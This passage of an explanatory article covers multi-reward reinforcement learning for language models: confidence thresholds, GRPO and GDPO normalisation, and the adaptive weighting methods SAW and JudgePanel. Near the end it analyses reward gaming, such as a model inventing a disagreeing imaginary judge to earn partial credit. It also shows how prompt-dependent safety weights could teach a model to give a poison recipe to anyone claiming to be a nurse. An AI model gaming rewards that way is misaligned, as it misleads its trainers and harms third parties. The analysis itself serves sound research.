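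Training was more successful when the model stated its confidence p with each answer and a separate rule compared p with the threshold. Averaging a rescaled version of the reward over all thresholds gives 2p − p² for a correct answer and −p² for a wrong one. The model gets the highest average reward by reporting its true confidence. If it is 80% sure, it averages 0.64 by reporting 0.8, 0.60 by claiming certainty and 0.55 by reporting 0.5. On a difficult maths test, allowing the model to abstain improved its ratio of correct to wrong answers by 0.806 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.207 for the much larger GPT-5.

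### How normalisation erased the penalty

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, offer a different explanation for the first failure. Wu and colleagues had trained with GRPO (group relative policy optimization). Unlike PPO, GRPO needs no network to estimate values. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and calculates each answer's advantage by comparing it with the rest of the group:

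A = (R − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose a group has two wrong answers and two abstentions. At t = 0.75 the rewards are −3, −3, 0 and 0. Their mean is −1.5 and their standard deviation is 1.5, so the advantages are −1, −1, 1 and 1. At t = 0.9 the rewards are −9, −9, 0 and 0, but the advantages are the same because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the larger penalty.

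This happens in every group with only two different rewards. If all rewards are equal, every advantage is zero. The size of the penalty affects the advantages only if a group contains a correct answer, a wrong answer and an abstention, and He and colleagues found that such groups were rare and became rarer during training.

RLEC subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. This restores the difference between thresholds, but the penalty for a mistake is then 81 times as large at t = 0.9 as at t = 0.1, so prompts with high thresholds can dominate the updates and make training unstable. RLEC therefore multiplies all rewards for a prompt by (1 − t)ᵇ and raises b steadily from 0 to 1 during training. By the end, the reward for a correct answer is 1 − t and the penalty for a wrong one is t, so the penalty at t = 0.9 is only 9 times as large as at t = 0.1.

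RLEC changes the reward throughout training, but the best policy stays the same because the factor scales every reward for a given prompt equally. Answering is still the better choice only when q is above t. Unlike an agent whose rewards double while it is hungry, the model has no later reward to weigh against the current one, because each prompt is a separate episode.

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 30,000 maths and general knowledge questions and tested it on eight benchmarks. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions the model declined to answer rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%. The threshold barely affected models trained with Wu and colleagues' original method or with a fixed penalty. This is good evidence that one model can learn several levels of caution, which earlier researchers had doubted. But at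 the 0.9 threshold, which asks for 90% accuracy, the model averaged only 81%.

### A separate normalisation for each reward

When there are several rewards, GRPO's division by the standard deviation can also erase the difference between earning one of them and earning more. Suppose a model writes two answers, and each can earn 1 point for correctness and 1 for format. If one answer earns nothing, the advantages are −1 and 1 whether the other earns one point or both.

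*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) normalises each reward within the group before adding the rewards together. With two rewards, an answer that wins on one then has an advantage of 1, and an answer that wins on both has an advantage of 2. A second normalisation, over the whole batch of prompts, keeps the updates at a stable size. Weights multiply the normalised advantages, so a reward no longer gains influence just because its scale is larger. *APE* (2026) has since used GDPO to train a system that improves image-generation prompts, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) has used it for a search agent.

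Liu and colleagues first tested GDPO on tool calling, in which a model has to request the right function from a program in the right format. With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, average accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 30.2% for GRPO, and 80.7% of outputs were correctly formatted, compared with 76.3%. Removing the division from GRPO, as RLEC does, lowered accuracy to 29.3%, and no outputs had the correct format. This is probably because correctness scores ranged from −3 to 3 and format scores only from 0 to 1, so without the division the format reward had little influence. GDPO would not have preserved the confidence threshold either, because the penalty is part of a single reward, which GDPO also divides by its standard deviation.

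Changing the weights often has less effect than a designer would expect. Liu and colleagues also trained models to solve maths problems in at most 4,000 tokens, with one reward for correctness and one for length. The length reward was much easier to earn, and models earned almost all of it within about 100 training steps, while their accuracy dropped at first. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often answers exceeded the limit, but cutting it to 0.25 clearly made long answers more common.

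Making the length reward conditional on a correct answer worked better. A model with 7 billion parameters trained this way with GDPO solved 57.7% of problems from AIME, a difficult maths competition, up from 53.1%, but 12.3% of its answers exceeded the length limit, up from 0.2%. Before any of this training, the model solved 55.4% and exceeded the limit 85.6% of the time.

### Weights that follow the spread of the scores

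The rules so far depend on the prompt or the answer. Another approach is to revise the weights as training goes on, because models learn some rewards faster than others. He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, base the weights on how much each reward still varies. For every batch of answers, they calculate each reward's *coefficient of variation* (CV), which is its standard deviation divided by its mean. A reward's weight is its share of the total:

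weight = its CV / sum of all CVs

If two rewards have CVs of 0.6 and 0.2, their weights are 0.75 and 0.25. When a reward is either 0 or 1 and a fraction m of answers earn a 1, its CV is √((1 − m)/m). This is 1 when half of the answers succeed, 0.33 when 90% do and 0.1 when 99% do. As the model learns to earn one reward more reliably, weight therefore shifts to the others.

The argument for this rule is that the small differences remaining in a reward the model has mastered are mostly noise, which GDPO amplifies by rescaling every reward to the same spread. In an example from *SAW*, differences of 0.05 in a nearly mastered reward become advantages of 1.41, almost as large as the 1.73 that a real difference produces in the other reward. If this changes how several answers rank, the model learns from the noise.

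The CV also depends on where a scale starts. If scores have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, the CV is 0.5. Adding 3 to every score, so that none is negative, lowers the CV to 0.2 even though the answers are the same. SAW has to make such a shift for the correctness reward in tool calling, which can be as low as −3. He, Bi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

### Weights that follow the distance to a target

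*JudgePanel* uses targets instead. Its purpose is to train a model with 14 billion parameters to compare two answers by writing out a discussion among several imaginary judges. Four rewards cover the verdict, the quality of the discussion, whether the discussion was worth having, and the format. Every five steps, the program compares each reward's average with a target and adjusts the weight w:

1. It calculates the gap, which is the target minus the average.
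2. It multiplies w by 1 + 0.5 × gap if the reward is below its target, or by 1 + 0.1 × gap if it is above.
3. It limits the result to a range, from 3 to 10 for the verdict and from 1 to 4 for the other rewards.
4. The new weight is 30% of the old weight plus 70% of this result.

Suppose the verdict has a weight of 5, a target of 0.95 and an average of 0.75. The gap is 0.2, so the second step gives 5 × 1.1 = 5.5, and the new weight is 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 5.5 = 5.35. If the gap stays at 0.2, the weight is close to its limit of 10 after about 50 steps. Like a Lagrange multiplier, the weight keeps rising as long as the gap lasts.

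Weights fall far more slowly than they rise. The format reward has a target of 0.99 and can't average more than 1, so its weight drops by at most 0.07% per update. In practice, a reward the model has mastered loses influence mainly because the other weights grow.

The two rules can give the same reward different weights. If every answer in a batch scores 0.3 on a reward, the CV is zero and SAW gives the reward no weight, while JudgePanel raises its weight because the average is far below the target. This difference has no effect on that batch, since equal scores produce no advantages. But when the first better answer appears, JudgePanel already gives the reward a large weight.

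Qian and colleagues say that the contribution of mastered rewards vanishes under GDPO, while He, Bi and colleagues say that it is inflated. They can both be right because the effect differs between groups of answers. If 99% of answers earn a format point, about 96% of groups of four have identical format scores, so the format reward contributes nothing in those groups. In the remaining groups, a single failure counts in full.

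### Gains over fixed weights

The next table compares fixed and adaptive weights under both training algorithms. SAW was tested on tool calling and on summaries of Reddit posts, which another language model scored out of 20. JudgePanel was tested on two benchmarks for judging answers. All other figures are percentages.

| Method and test | GRPO, fixed | GRPO, adaptive | GDPO, fixed | GDPO, adaptive |
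|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAW, tool calling, 1.5 billion parameters | 32.55 | 33.53 | 33.82 | 34.02 |
| SAW, tool calling, 3 billion parameters | 36.27 | 36.35 | 35.58 | 36.62 |
| SAW, summaries, 1.5 billion parameters | 18.20 | 18.80 | 18.80 | 19.07 |
| JudgePanel, RewardBench | 87.45 | 89.98 | 89.74 | 91.33 |
| JudgePanel, RM-Bench | 83.98 | 85.64 | 84.98 | 87.54 |

Adaptive weights did better in all ten comparisons, but several of SAW's gains were tiny. He, Bi and colleagues averaged four evaluations of each trained model, which doesn't show how much the result would change if they trained the model again. SAW's strongest practical advantage may be that it added less than 3% to the time per training step, while a rival method that compares the gradients of the different rewards added 159% to 189% and had similar results.

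JudgePanel's gains are larger, at 1.6 to 2.6 points. However, neither paper compares its method with fixed weights set to the average of the adaptive ones, a comparison the AdaGamma study did make for discount factors. The gains may therefore come from better average weights rather than from varying the weights by context.

The order in which models master rewards varies, which is a reason to adjust the weights based on measured progress instead of a planned schedule. In SAW's tool-calling runs, the correctness reward levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, and the format reward did so later. In JudgePanel, the format reward levelled off first, after about 50 steps.

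### Does a moving target unsettle training?

GRPO and GDPO calculate advantages from new answers scored with the current weights, so they have no stored value estimates to go out of date when the rewards are revised. The model still has to follow a changing objective, and weights that swing widely could make it lose what it has just learned.

These studies contain little evidence that changing the weights during training makes it unstable. The clearest breakdown happened with fixed weights, when Liu and colleagues' GRPO run on maths problems began to lose accuracy after about 400 steps. GDPO, also with fixed weights, kept improving. In the RLEC experiments, the problem came from the size of the penalties, and changing the scale during training was part of the solution.

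JudgePanel limits its weights, averages them with earlier values and updates them only every five steps. These precautions are sensible, but Qian and colleagues don't report results without them. SAW recalculates its weights for every batch without using earlier values. With the 2,048 answers per batch in its tool-calling runs, chance alone would typically change the CV of a reward with a 99% success rate by about a tenth, so large jumps are unlikely, though the risk would be higher with small batches.

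### Rewards that attract weight for the wrong reason

SAW assumes that a reward that varies still has something to teach the model, but a noisy reward varies too. If a faulty judge gives random scores between 0 and 1, their CV is about 0.58. When these scores are combined with a real reward that 80% of answers earn, which has a CV of 0.5, the random scores get 54% of the weight. When 99% of answers earn the real reward, the random scores get 85%. The model can never learn to improve the random scores, so they continue to receive weight, much as the television in the maze continued to attract the curious agents.

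JudgePanel's rule has the same weakness, because random scores average 0.5 and stay below any high target, but its upper limits stop the weight from growing indefinitely. Neither paper tested a deliberately noisy reward, so the harm one would do in practice is unknown.

Giving a reward too little weight may be a more serious mistake. If 99% of answers are safe and 50% are helpful, SAW gives safety only 9% of the weight. The rationale is that the remaining variation is noise, but the 1% of harmful answers may be what the developer most needs to eliminate. SAW's experiments included no safety reward. Developers can multiply its weights by fixed priorities, and a lower limit like JudgePanel's would also help. Limiting the rate of harmful answers would address the problem more directly.

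Models can also game rewards for the way an answer looks. In JudgePanel, a wrong final verdict still earns 0.3 of the verdict reward if any of the imaginary judges gave the right one at the start. A model that is unsure can therefore improve its chance of getting partial reward by inventing a judge who disagrees. As evidence that the discussions are real, Qian and colleagues report that when a judge changed its vote, the final verdict was right 91.0% of the time on RewardBench, far above the 50% they would expect from random changes. But the model was right 91.3% of the time overall, so its verdicts were no more accurate when a vote changed. The discussion may still have helped if those cases were harder. Removing the reward for discussion quality lowered accuracy by about three points, so that reward did affect what the model learned.

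### Learning where a lapse is cheap

When weights depend on the prompt, a model can learn which prompts give a bad answer a higher reward than a good one. Suppose a developer sets the safety weight to 1 for users who say they are nurses and 2 for everyone else. In the opening example, answering the request for poison then earns 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 more reward than refusing if the user claims to be a nurse, and 0.3 less otherwise. Training would teach the model to give the recipe to anyone who claims to be a nurse.

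RLEC shows that even a small model can learn to treat mistakes as more serious in one context than in another. The model answered far more questions when the prompt stated a low threshold, as intended. The experiments suggest that a model could also exploit a weight in ways its designers didn't want, but they don't show this happening.

It matters who controls the context. A user who states a low confidence threshold is usually the one harmed by the extra mistakes, and so has a reason to state it honestly. But someone who wants a dangerous answer benefits from a low safety weight, while other people are harmed.
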